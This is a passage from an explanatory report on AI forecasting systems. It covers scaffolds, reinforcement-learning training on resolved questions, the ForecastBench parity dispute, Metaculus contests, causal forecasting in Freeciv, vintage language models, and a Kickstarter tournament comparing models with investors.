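The written explanation listed four obstacles. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of work on vaccines has failed. Under the project's plan, products would go on sale in five to seven years or more, which leaves little time for trials and mass use. People may not bother with a regular nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. Nobody routinely counts colds across the American population, so it would be hard to show that their number had halved.

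FutureSearch's explanation did not show how these obstacles add up to 7%. For illustration, someone could get there by giving a 30% chance to a treatment that works, 60% to its arriving in time if it does, 50% to enough people then using it, and 80% to anyone being able to measure the result:

*0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.072.*

The last factor is unrelated to how many people catch colds. Without it, the answer is 9%, which is the figure a philanthropist should care about.

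Nobody can score this forecast until 2040. Alexander got 8.8% from a rival system made by Preseen, and a human superforecaster gave him 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the question. FutureSearch's system, at 7%, therefore gave roughly the answer a skilled person would, much faster. The agreement is weaker evidence that 7% is right, because all three probably relied on much the same public information.

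### Which parts matter

Other companies disclose less than Cassi. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Torchcast told the institute that it uses several agents to gather evidence and produce different perspectives on a question, and that it combines its own models with commercial ones. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the British company Mantic gives its models paywalled datasets, and that Preseen is trying to score news pundits' track records to decide which pundits to use. Some developers get models from different companies to research parts of a question and then debate the answer.

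The same article suggests that such extras may not be decisive. In a forecasting contest that ended in September 2026, a man in Texas beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. He had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot.

Researchers can measure what a component contributes by removing it and running the same questions again. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running note of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open, and updates the note after every search. Murphy scored it with an index that gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for answering 50% every time. The basic system scored 69.4 without market prices. Removing web search lowered the score by 4.6 points, removing the running note lowered it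 by 3.0, and using one run instead of five lowered it by 1.2.

Making all the searches at once, instead of choosing each one based on the results of the last, reduced performance by 3.8 points overall. All of that drop came from questions about data series, such as share prices. Searching all at once did no measurable harm on questions from prediction markets, which are more like strategic questions.

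Search may also matter less once it is good enough. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes eleven bots that used the same model with different search setups. Their scores were so close that luck could explain the differences.

FutureSearch keeps the internals of its commercial system private, but Liptay and colleagues, who work there, have published figures for a research version. A typical single agent makes 10 to 20 searches and page requests, reads 5 to 20 pages in full and takes five or six minutes. The researchers improved on the best single agent by averaging several runs, supplying forecasts on related questions, correcting for past calibration, asking first about a longer period, and checking the written reasons for biases. This lowered the Brier score from 0.130 to 0.119 and roughly tripled the cost, to $1.68 a question. The improved system also put more emphasis on how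 its forecast might be wrong, which was among the three most prominent features of 38% of its explanations, compared with 10% of the single agent's.

### Learning from questions that have already resolved

Developers can also change the model itself by training it on forecasts. Waiting for real events would make this very slow, but *OpenForecaster* describes a way to avoid the wait. A model's training text ends at a certain date, so developers can treat later events as if they were still in the future. They can take questions from prediction markets or, as in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), generate them from daily news, and then use the known outcomes as the answers.

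The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's better attempts and makes similar ones more likely. In Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, the reward for a forecast is

*r = 1 − (p − y)²*,

which is 1 minus the Brier score, with *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question, answers 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The rewards are 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96, with an average of 0.70. Training makes the reasoning behind the last two attempts more likely and the reasoning behind the first two less likely. On this one question the boldest answer does best, but over thousands of questions a model that is too bold loses more than it gains.

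*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common version of this method, which also divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, can pull a model away from honest probabilities. The paper also separates a forecaster's error into two parts, one from failing to find the available evidence and one from turning the evidence it has into the wrong probability. Its training method aims to reduce both. The model forecasts each event at several dates, so 1,028 events supplied 3,965 training tasks.

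Training of this kind has improved models' forecasts. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that Mantic trained an open OpenAI model on about 10,000 resolved questions and raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0. That put it about level with the best general models. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved a smaller model's Brier score by 27%.

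Afifi and colleagues also trained their small model to search for information, whereas Mantic had prepared the research beforehand. The model learned to search less, its calibration error fell by 31%, and it scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 (lower is better). The training made it competitive with large models, but all of them did badly without the market price, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers had chosen ones that traders considered undecided, but the market price still scored 0.189.

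The same supply of old questions lets developers test changes to a scaffold. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a set of 1,907 resolved questions, each with a frozen collection of web pages from before the outcome was known. The company can change an instruction and have graded answers to all of the questions within hours, for about $2,000. Human forecasters can't be retested on past questions this way because they can't forget the outcomes.

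All of this fails if the system has access to the answer, a fault that researchers call leakage. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, discard pages with later dates, and have a second model check every remaining result. Murphy, who uses similar defences, later found a remaining leakage rate of about 1.5%. Answers can also leak through the model's training text. Liptay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training text ran to January 2026, seemed to use information about their late-2025 questions that nobody could have had at the time.

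Outcome rewards can also reinforce bad reasoning when the answer turns out to be right. Afifi and colleagues show their trained agent's work on whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. Although the forecast was made as of 11 June 2026, the agent searched for Trump's 2024 campaign positions and listed what he would do if elected in 2024 as an uncertainty. It gave a probability of 20%, and because no meeting took place, it received an excellent Brier score of 0.04. Such luck should even out over thousands of questions, but a company makes only a few large decisions.

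### From forecasts to advice

Advice requires more than an accurate probability. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with Preseen, argues that a decision-maker also needs to know why an outcome is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and what the alternatives are. A philanthropist cannot tell from FutureSearch's 7% whether the project raises the chance of halving colds from 6% or from 1%, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

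An adviser has to come up with options, compare them, and state the values behind the comparison. Suppose one plan has a 7% chance of halving colds and another has a 20% chance of cutting them by a quarter. The first prevents 3.5% of colds on average and the second prevents 5%. A funder who wants to prevent the most colds should choose the second, but one who wants to show that colds can be beaten might reasonably choose the first.

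Comparing actions also requires causal forecasts, which are estimates of what difference an action would make. Conditional forecasts are estimates of what will happen if some other event happens. Imagine 100 companies, of which 50 are in trouble. Forty of the troubled companies fire their chief executives, and none of the other 60 companies do. Firing the chief executive raises a troubled company's chance of making a profit three years later from 30% to 40%, while a healthy company has a 90% chance. Of the companies that fired their chief executives, 40% will be profitable, compared with 48 of the 60 that didn't, or 80%.

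Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a board that treated them as advice would keep a chief executive it should replace. Telling the forecaster which companies are in trouble would solve the problem here, but real boards often act on things outsiders can't see. Alexander suggests asking an AI forecaster for the causal answer, although he accepts that nobody could be certain afterwards that it was right.

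Some forecasting companies say they are moving towards advice. Mantic's co-founder told AFP that the most advanced models can now write their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic also supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. These scenarios help the company spot risks, but it still has to decide what to do about them.

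*Beyond Black Boxes* describes Aristotle, a research system whose designers accept Felin's view that strategy means forming a causal theory of how to create value, and that language models can't do real causal reasoning by themselves. They therefore built the procedure for forming a theory into the software around the models. Ten assistants, all running on OpenAI models, each have one job, and a coordinating program decides which should handle a request.

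Two assistants help the user state the problem. Four work on the theory: one suggests theories, one draws a diagram of what causes what, one coaches the user and one checks the logic. The last four evaluate the theory by helping to assign probabilities to the parts of the diagram, estimating what the theory would be worth if true, testing its assumptions and comparing it with rival theories. For a startup that wants to reduce restaurant food waste, the diagram might show better demand forecasts leading to smaller orders, and smaller orders to less waste. The user could then test whether restaurants would order less.

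Aristotle is a "copilot", so the manager makes the judgments and the assistants give structure and suggestions. The designers have tested only a reduced version, in an experiment on managers. That version has a coordinator, an assistant that suggests theories and a coach, but leaves out all the parts that state the problem and evaluate the theory, so the experiment can't show whether those parts work.

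*Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes two tools that nobody has fully built. The first would let people ask about the future as easily as they search the web. If a user asked how good British AI will be in two years, the tool would turn this into several precise questions, forecast the answer to each, and explain how those answers might differ from what the user had in mind.

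The second sketch is closer to a strategic adviser. The user describes a situation and a possible action, and the tool identifies the main people and forces involved. Models then play those people, while another model acts as "game master", deciding what their choices lead to. The tool runs the story hundreds of times, counts how often each outcome occurs, and looks for points where a small change would have made a large difference. The user can then try a different action and compare the results.

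These counts are not ordinary probabilities, because they depend on the game master's assumptions. If it wrongly treats price cuts as always starting price wars, every simulated price cut will start one, and a thousand runs will repeat the error and make it look better supported.

### Why whole strategies give no equal signal

To train Aristotle or the game master the way Mantic trained its forecaster, a developer would need a reward for good strategies. The natural reward is the value of what happened after the chosen action minus the value of what would have happened after the best alternative. The actual outcome may take years to appear, and nobody can observe the alternative one. Afifi and colleagues' forecasting questions, by contrast, resolved within 90 days, and the actual outcome was enough to score each forecast.

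Developers could instead have experts or other models rate strategies, but unless the raters agree on what is good, a system trained on their ratings would mostly learn their individual tastes. In the Aristotle experiment, two experts and two AI models rated managers' plans for the food-waste startup from 1 to 5. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the two models scored 0.07 with each other and about 0.10 with the experts. The models' agreement with the experts rose to 0.23 when the researchers only sorted the plans into a top, middle and bottom third.

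Forethought suggests running scenarios on historical situations and using accuracy on the parts that can be checked to decide how far to trust the rest. Liptay and colleagues want to add conditional questions to their tests because these may be more useful for strategic decisions. That would bring the training closer to strategy, but a test can score only the questions whose conditions are met.

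## Forecasting tournaments between AI systems and people

Forecasts with no condition attached are easier to score than conditional ones, because anyone can check them once the date arrives. AI systems and people have therefore competed mostly on these, and by the summer of 2026 the best systems forecast about as well as the best people. But tournament questions are much narrower than strategic ones, and it is unclear how much of the skill carries over to strategic questions.

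### How ForecastBench compares people with machines

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public test, issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program writes half of them, called dataset questions, from templates and public data series. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives the example of whether the Philippines will have more riots in a certain 30 days than its 30-day average over the past year. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. Market questions are closer to strategy because they more often concern one-off events with no data series to extend. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

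Entrants who join at different times answer different questions, and some questions are much easier than others. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score. For a market question, the difficulty is the market's Brier score. Suppose the market gives an event a 60% chance, a forecaster gives it 70%, and it happens. The market scores 0.16 and the forecaster scores 0.09, so the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from all the entrants' results, adjusting for each entrant's skill.

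According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the human standard comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions on a single day in July 2024. Newer AI systems never answered those questions, so the institute can compare them with the superforecasters only indirectly, through market prices and through older models that answered some of the same questions as the newer ones.

### The parity dispute

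In October 2025 the superforecasters still led the best model, GPT-4.5, by 0.081 to 0.101 on the Forecasting Research Institute's adjusted scores, which are rescaled to resemble ordinary Brier scores (lower is better). In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. Its test for a difference in accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and a difference remains quite possible for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, given their lower p-values.

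Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. On dataset questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of them in the preliminary results. That is less surprising, because computers are good at looking up a data series and working out how often it rises.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with how people had performed two years earlier. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's forecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. Some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really about data.

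The age of the snapshot could bias the comparison either way. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by a given margin is harder now, so the comparison favors the superforecasters. It favors the AI systems if superforecasters have become more accurate, perhaps by using AI themselves. The point about teamwork limits the parity finding but doesn't refute it. AI systems have matched the median of 39 separate human forecasts, which is an easier target than the forecast of a team that debates for a week.

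### Copying the market

On market questions, entrants can see the market's price from about ten days before their forecasts are due, so they can do well by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5 had done almost exactly that. Its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus worked out what a pure copier would score. The leaderboard now uses the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

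*Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100*,

so that always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The institute's own basic models, which can't search the web, scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. About three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than that. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so both added something to the price they saw. (The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right".)

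Dominus also ran a stricter test on 527 forecasters and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market and that none was clearly better, after allowing for the number of tests. He says the test compares forecasters with the market price they were given, but his calculation uses the price on the due date, which is ten days more recent and somewhat more accurate. Considered alone, Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat that later price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks it fair to consider these two alone because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute singled out Cassi's system because it was already at the top of the leaderboard, and luck may have helped put it there.

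The institute told Dominus that the fresher price is the right comparison for systems with tools. It had itself reported GPT-4.5's copying, and it has kept a separate leaderboard for models that don't see prices. In its July announcement, it also listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and said the results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. Good Judgment expects a second round like the first to fix little. It wants an ongoing contest in which forecasters update their answers and decision-makers choose the topics.

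Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters put the probability of the September 2025 rate cut at 100% beforehand, while the market probability was in the low 90s. This success is smaller than it sounds, because a forecaster who gives a 92% probability to something that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, which is very hard to distinguish from the zero earned by a 100% forecast without many such questions.

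### Live contests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run a cleaner comparison. In early 2026, ten professional forecasters and the leading bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined each group's forecasts into one team forecast. The bot team scored −1.25, where zero means the teams are equally accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous comparison, from the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03. Good Judgment cites Metaculus as finding that its professionals win "by a large margin", which was true of the 2025 comparison but not of the 2026 one.

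Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot, so a client choosing one forecaster in the spring of 2026 would probably have done slightly better with a professional. The professionals also outscored the bots on 64% of the questions. The teams' overall scores were nearly equal because the bots tended to have larger margins on the questions they won.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and machines. In the one decided on 5 September 2026, an AI won for the first time, and AI systems also took second and fifth place. Hindustan Times reports that hundreds entered and that the questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. It adds that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

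The cup's scoring gave the most points to entrants who were closest to the right answer for longest, which favours anyone who checks every question constantly. Telling the Future describes how Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. Few people would do that for a share of a $5,000 prize. Such diligence is also useful to a client, but it means the AI systems' lead comes partly from effort and not only from better judgment.

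The rankings also change a lot between tournaments. Preseen came third in the spring cup but missed the top five in the summer cup. *Telling the Future* compares such results to exhibition matches.

### Trading profits

A system that only copies a market's prices can't make money by betting against them, so trading profits could help settle the argument over copying. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Hindustan Times calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the cup, gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September.

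The first gain could have been luck, because so many people bet on prediction markets. If every price on a market is fair and there are no fees, a bettor's chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million is at most 35 divided by 1.94 million, or about 1 in 55,000, whatever the betting strategy. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. If a million of them had gambled as aggressively as possible with no skill, up to 18 could be expected to do as well, and newspapers are more likely to write about those winners than about everyone who lost.

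The trader was also one of the few people building a leading AI forecaster, so luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for a random user. But the profit doesn't show what kind of skill was involved, because reacting to news a minute before everyone else can be very profitable without any foresight about the next year. A list of the bets, with the price and the system's probability for each, would show much more than the starting and final sums. FutureSearch's 6% gain is too small, and over too short a period, to prove much in either direction.

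Trading is also an unusually favorable setting for a forecaster, because a trader can make hundreds of small bets, skip any question that looks too hard, and stop when the system performs badly. A company deciding whether to build a factory can't do any of these things.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

Boards usually want to know what will happen if they act, which requires a conditional forecast. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, according to Astral Codex Ten. Experts at the institute told the blog's author, Scott Alexander, that they expected gradual improvement. They would not guess whether current systems were better or worse at conditional forecasting than the average smart person, but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a proper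 test.

Even good conditional forecasts would not be advice, as the example of the companies that fired their chief executives showed. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer may well be yes, because voters may turn to the Democrats when the economy is already bad, and it may then stay bad.

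Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is bad at the time of the election. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of still being bad in 2027, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The chance of a bad economy in 2027 is then

*after a Democratic win: (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 53%*

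*after a Democratic loss: (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 33%*.

A perfect conditional forecaster would report a gap of about 20 percentage points, even though the election has no effect on the economy in this example.

The gap disappears if the forecaster also specifies the state of the economy on election day. The institute's experts suggested doing this with many more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask a person about but feasible with an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The forecaster might miss an important variable. The method also fails if the forecaster holds fixed something that the decision changes. For example, if an election harms the economy by damaging business confidence, comparing only cases with equal confidence will hide the harm.

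FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that Claude Opus 5 estimated a 62% chance of an AI-caused disaster costing over $1 billion if Congress passed a law pausing the training of advanced AI, and an 8% chance if it did not. The model gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that if it did pass, some shock had probably just frightened Congress. A policymaker who saw only the two disaster estimates could wrongly conclude that the model expected the pause to cause disasters.

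FutureSearch's remedy is to tell its forecaster to imagine being in the room with someone who is about to decide, and to predict the outcome of each option separately. The company says this works when one identifiable person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon, and can't easily reverse the decision. A foundation officer awarding a grant usually meets these conditions. A board deciding whether to fire its chief executive doesn't, if only because several people are deciding. FutureSearch judges from the system's reasoning that it does as well as a great human adviser. But the company's published accuracy record covers ordinary forecasts, so there is no comparable evidence that its forecasts of each option's effects are right.

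### Replaying history in a computer game

A computer game can be saved and played again, whereas nobody can rerun an election with the other winner. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization* in which rival nations found cities, develop technologies and fight over territory. Computer-controlled nations play up to turn 60. The forecaster then gets a report of the game so far, in one case about 300 lines of text and six maps, and answers questions such as whether the Komi, who have 19 cities, will have more than 25 at turn 240. The program then plays on and scores the answer.

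To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and continue from the copy. In one pilot they turned a nation's government into a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. Because they made these changes from outside the game, a hidden cause such as the bad economy in Alexander's example can't explain them.

Nine models, all from 2025, took part. When told about the change, each model on average predicted the altered games better than its original forecasts did, but the gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions but 0.360 on those about the new republic, which is worse than always answering 50%. Adding a meaningless condition barely changed its score, so the word "if" did not cause the worse result. The models seem to have adjusted for the change of government in roughly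 the right direction, without being able to predict how the game would turn out.

The pilots scored predictions of the altered game, which can differ from the effect of the change because a war might break out by chance in one copy and not in the other. To measure the effect properly, Lee and colleagues propose replaying each version many times and comparing how often each outcome occurs. They also plan questions about changes that happen naturally during play, which would show, as the current pilots can't, whether models mistake correlation for cause.

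Human results are missing too. Ten people tried 24 of the questions, and their combined forecast was no better than giving each possible answer equal probability.

Alexander argues that forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting Freeciv, but that the extra difficulty of causal questions may be similar in both. This similarity is plausible for simple changes such as extra gold, but less so for strategy against people, because Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, while a real competitor may change its plans after learning of a company's move. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another test built on Freeciv, warns that good scores do not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

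### Forecasts over years and decades

Strategic decisions often take years to play out, but the Metaculus Cup tests forecasts only four months ahead. More skilled people can make useful forecasts further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. A forecaster at Mantic thinks people still forecast better than machines over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this.

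Results from the game Freeciv hint at what may go wrong. The nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, slightly worse than always answering 50%. The models were particularly bad at predicting collapse. Lee and colleagues report that at the longest ranges, nations' treasuries fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts about half the time, instead of the expected 10%. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which uses the same game, reports that more capable models made worse forecasts when a nation had been growing fast but might suddenly fall. A company with ten good years behind it and a new competitor is in a similar situation.

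Researchers could test long-range foresight on real history if they had a capable forecaster that did not know what happened next. Telling a modern model to ignore what it knows doesn't work reliably, according to studies that *OracleProto* (2026) cites. The alternative is to train a model only on old texts. Owain Evans called such models "vintage" in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, and several now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on text from before 1913.

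A larger model, talkie, was trained on English books, newspapers, patents and other text published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, measured the probability it gave to each of nearly 5,000 short *New York Times* descriptions of historical events. The probabilities fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is a crude measure of foresight. A sentence about a satellite would get a low probability partly because of its vocabulary, even if the model had predicted that people would reach space.

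When asked, talkie doubted that there would be a second world war and imagined 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Many people in 1930 would probably have said much the same. The test was also flawed because the training data included some later text. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the model knows some details of the Second World War and Germany's division after it.

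Vintage models are also much weaker than current ones, since far less text survives from before 1931 and computers often misread the scanned pages. Poor forecasts from talkie would therefore be little evidence of what a modern system could do. Models with more recent cutoffs would help. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, so researchers could ask the 2005 model about 2015. But even a perfect vintage model would have only one history to predict. A forecaster who missed the Second World War would be wrong about thousands of later events for the same reason, so 5,000 events provide much less evidence than 5,000 independent tests would.

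Levine and colleagues also propose asking vintage models to come up with inventions made after their training cutoff, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. This would put Felin's thought experiment about Galileo into practice, and it would be closer to what Felin means by strategy than most forecasting questions are.

### Forecasting the progress of AI

Alexander reports that even the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that year.

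Forecasts about ForecastBench itself tended the same way. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Five months later the institute announced that AI had likely matched the standard. AI has yet to beat it, so 2028 may still be about right, but the institute's own method of extending a straight line through past scores looks better so far. In October 2025 it projected parity in November 2026.

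One explanation is that these failures amount to a single mistake. If AI in general improves faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and forecasting will all be too low, and even a good forecaster makes some large mistakes. The other possible explanation, which is more worrying for strategy, is that starting from a base rate works badly for AI and the hedgehog's method of trusting one big theory works better. In this case, the theory is that models keep improving as companies spend more on computing power.

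Subject knowledge may not solve the problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and domain experts about long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Telling an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help either. The institute's experts told Alexander that the forecaster then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

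This matters to anyone whose plans depend on how good AI will be, including many companies. It may also apply to other fields undergoing abrupt change, where strategic advice is most valuable and base rates are least useful.

### From tournament questions to a board's decision

The tournament results are good enough to justify using AI forecasters for short-range questions with clear answers. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch's takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. At that price, a board considering whether to fire its chief executive could ask a hundred questions, such as whether its largest customer will renew its contract by June or whether a regulator will open an inquiry this year.

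Strategic judgment also requires knowing which questions to ask. ForecastBench and Metaculus supply the questions, so they don't test how well AI systems frame problems, find options or weigh the results. Good Judgment's proposed contest would at least use questions that decision-makers care about, but people would still choose them.

Tournament scores also give equal weight to all questions of the same type. One of ForecastBench's dataset questions asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record in October 2025, and it counted as much as the question about riots in the Philippines. A company can survive being wrong about dozens of small matters if it is right about the one that could bankrupt it, but an average Brier score can't show whether a forecaster would get that one right.

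## Predicting which new ventures will succeed

Most startups return little, so investors in new companies depend on a few big successes. But they choose among many startups, so their judgment is easier to test than that of a board making one acquisition. The crowdfunding tournament run by Csaszar and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether language models can make such choices. The best models did better than the people, although a very crude rule would have done so too.

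### The Kickstarter tournament

Kickstarter is a website where people pledge money to a project, usually in return for the product once it exists. In autumn 2025 the researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money, had goals of at least $10,000, and had launched after the models' training text ended. They collected every prediction between 31 October and 2 November and posted them in a public archive before they knew the outcomes, so the models could not have seen the results.

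The forecasters read summaries of about 500 words that covered the product, the team and the risks but left out the project's name and how much it had raised. Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. In each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis and then predicted which project would raise more. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by number of wins.

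The researchers also recruited 346 American managers online. Each manager compared three pairs of projects, and the researchers combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects alone, on paper and on camera, so that they couldn't get help from AI.

The main measure was rank correlation, which compares a predicted ranking with the actual one:

*ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))*,

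where *d* is the gap between a project's predicted and actual places and *n* is the number of projects. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The researchers also reported pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a forecaster put in the right order, for which guessing gives 50%.

Suppose five projects finish in the order A, B, C, D, E. Someone who predicted B, A, C, E, D has four projects one place out, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, and 8 of the 10 pairs are in the right order. Someone who predicted E, A, B, C, D has 6 pairs in the right order, but ρ is 0, because squaring gives the four-place error on E a lot of weight.

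| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Value capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

Value capture is the money raised by the five projects a forecaster ranked highest, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. Gemini did much better than every human forecaster on the other two measures. The 19 models' average rank correlation was 0.51, so a typical model did slightly better than the best investor.

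A model's general reputation predicted its score poorly. Anthropic's two models finished near the bottom of the AI entries despite being among the strongest on most standard tests, and the smallest of Google's three Gemma models beat the largest. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, correlated with success in the tournament but explained only about a third of the variation between models.

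### How much the comparison proves

With only 30 projects, luck could explain some of the gaps. The evidence that Gemini is better than the best investor is fairly weak (p = 0.063). The evidence for a gap between Gemini and the managers is much stronger (p = 0.001). Gemini was also the best of 19 models, so luck probably raised its score a little.

Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 newer projects, and Gemini scored about 0.63 and a version of GPT-5 scored 0.69. These projects were harder to rank because more of them had raised almost no money, so the models' skill seems real. But no people took part in the second test, so the comparison with investors is still based on three people and 30 projects.

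The conditions also favoured the models somewhat. The models compared projects in pairs, because the researchers consider ranking a whole list at once error-prone, but the investors had to rank the whole list at once. The researchers told the models to act as expert crowdfunding analysts, whereas the managers' survey called the projects startup ventures, and the managers had to learn about the crowdfunding from the summaries. GPT-5 wrote those summaries, which probably didn't give it much of an advantage, since Google's Gemini won. But the summaries left out the photographs and design of the original pages, and people may lose more than models do when they can't see a product.

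The models' rankings may partly reflect whether each project was a physical product or software. Of the 30 projects, 13 were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. The physical products raised 95% of the money. The published totals imply that a forecaster who ranked every physical product above every piece of software, and tossed a coin for all other pairs, would have put 69% of pairs in the right order, slightly more than the best investor. This rule's rank correlation, with projects in each group treated as tied, is 0.63.

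This rule also works on the second set of projects, which is a useful check because such rules are easy to find after seeing the results. It orders about 67% of pairs correctly there and has a rank correlation of just under 0.6, close to Gemini's score. A good part of the models' advantage could therefore come from using the general pattern that Kickstarter's backers like gadgets and rarely pay for apps. The managers evidently didn't apply this base rate, which is useful but gives little insight into any particular venture.

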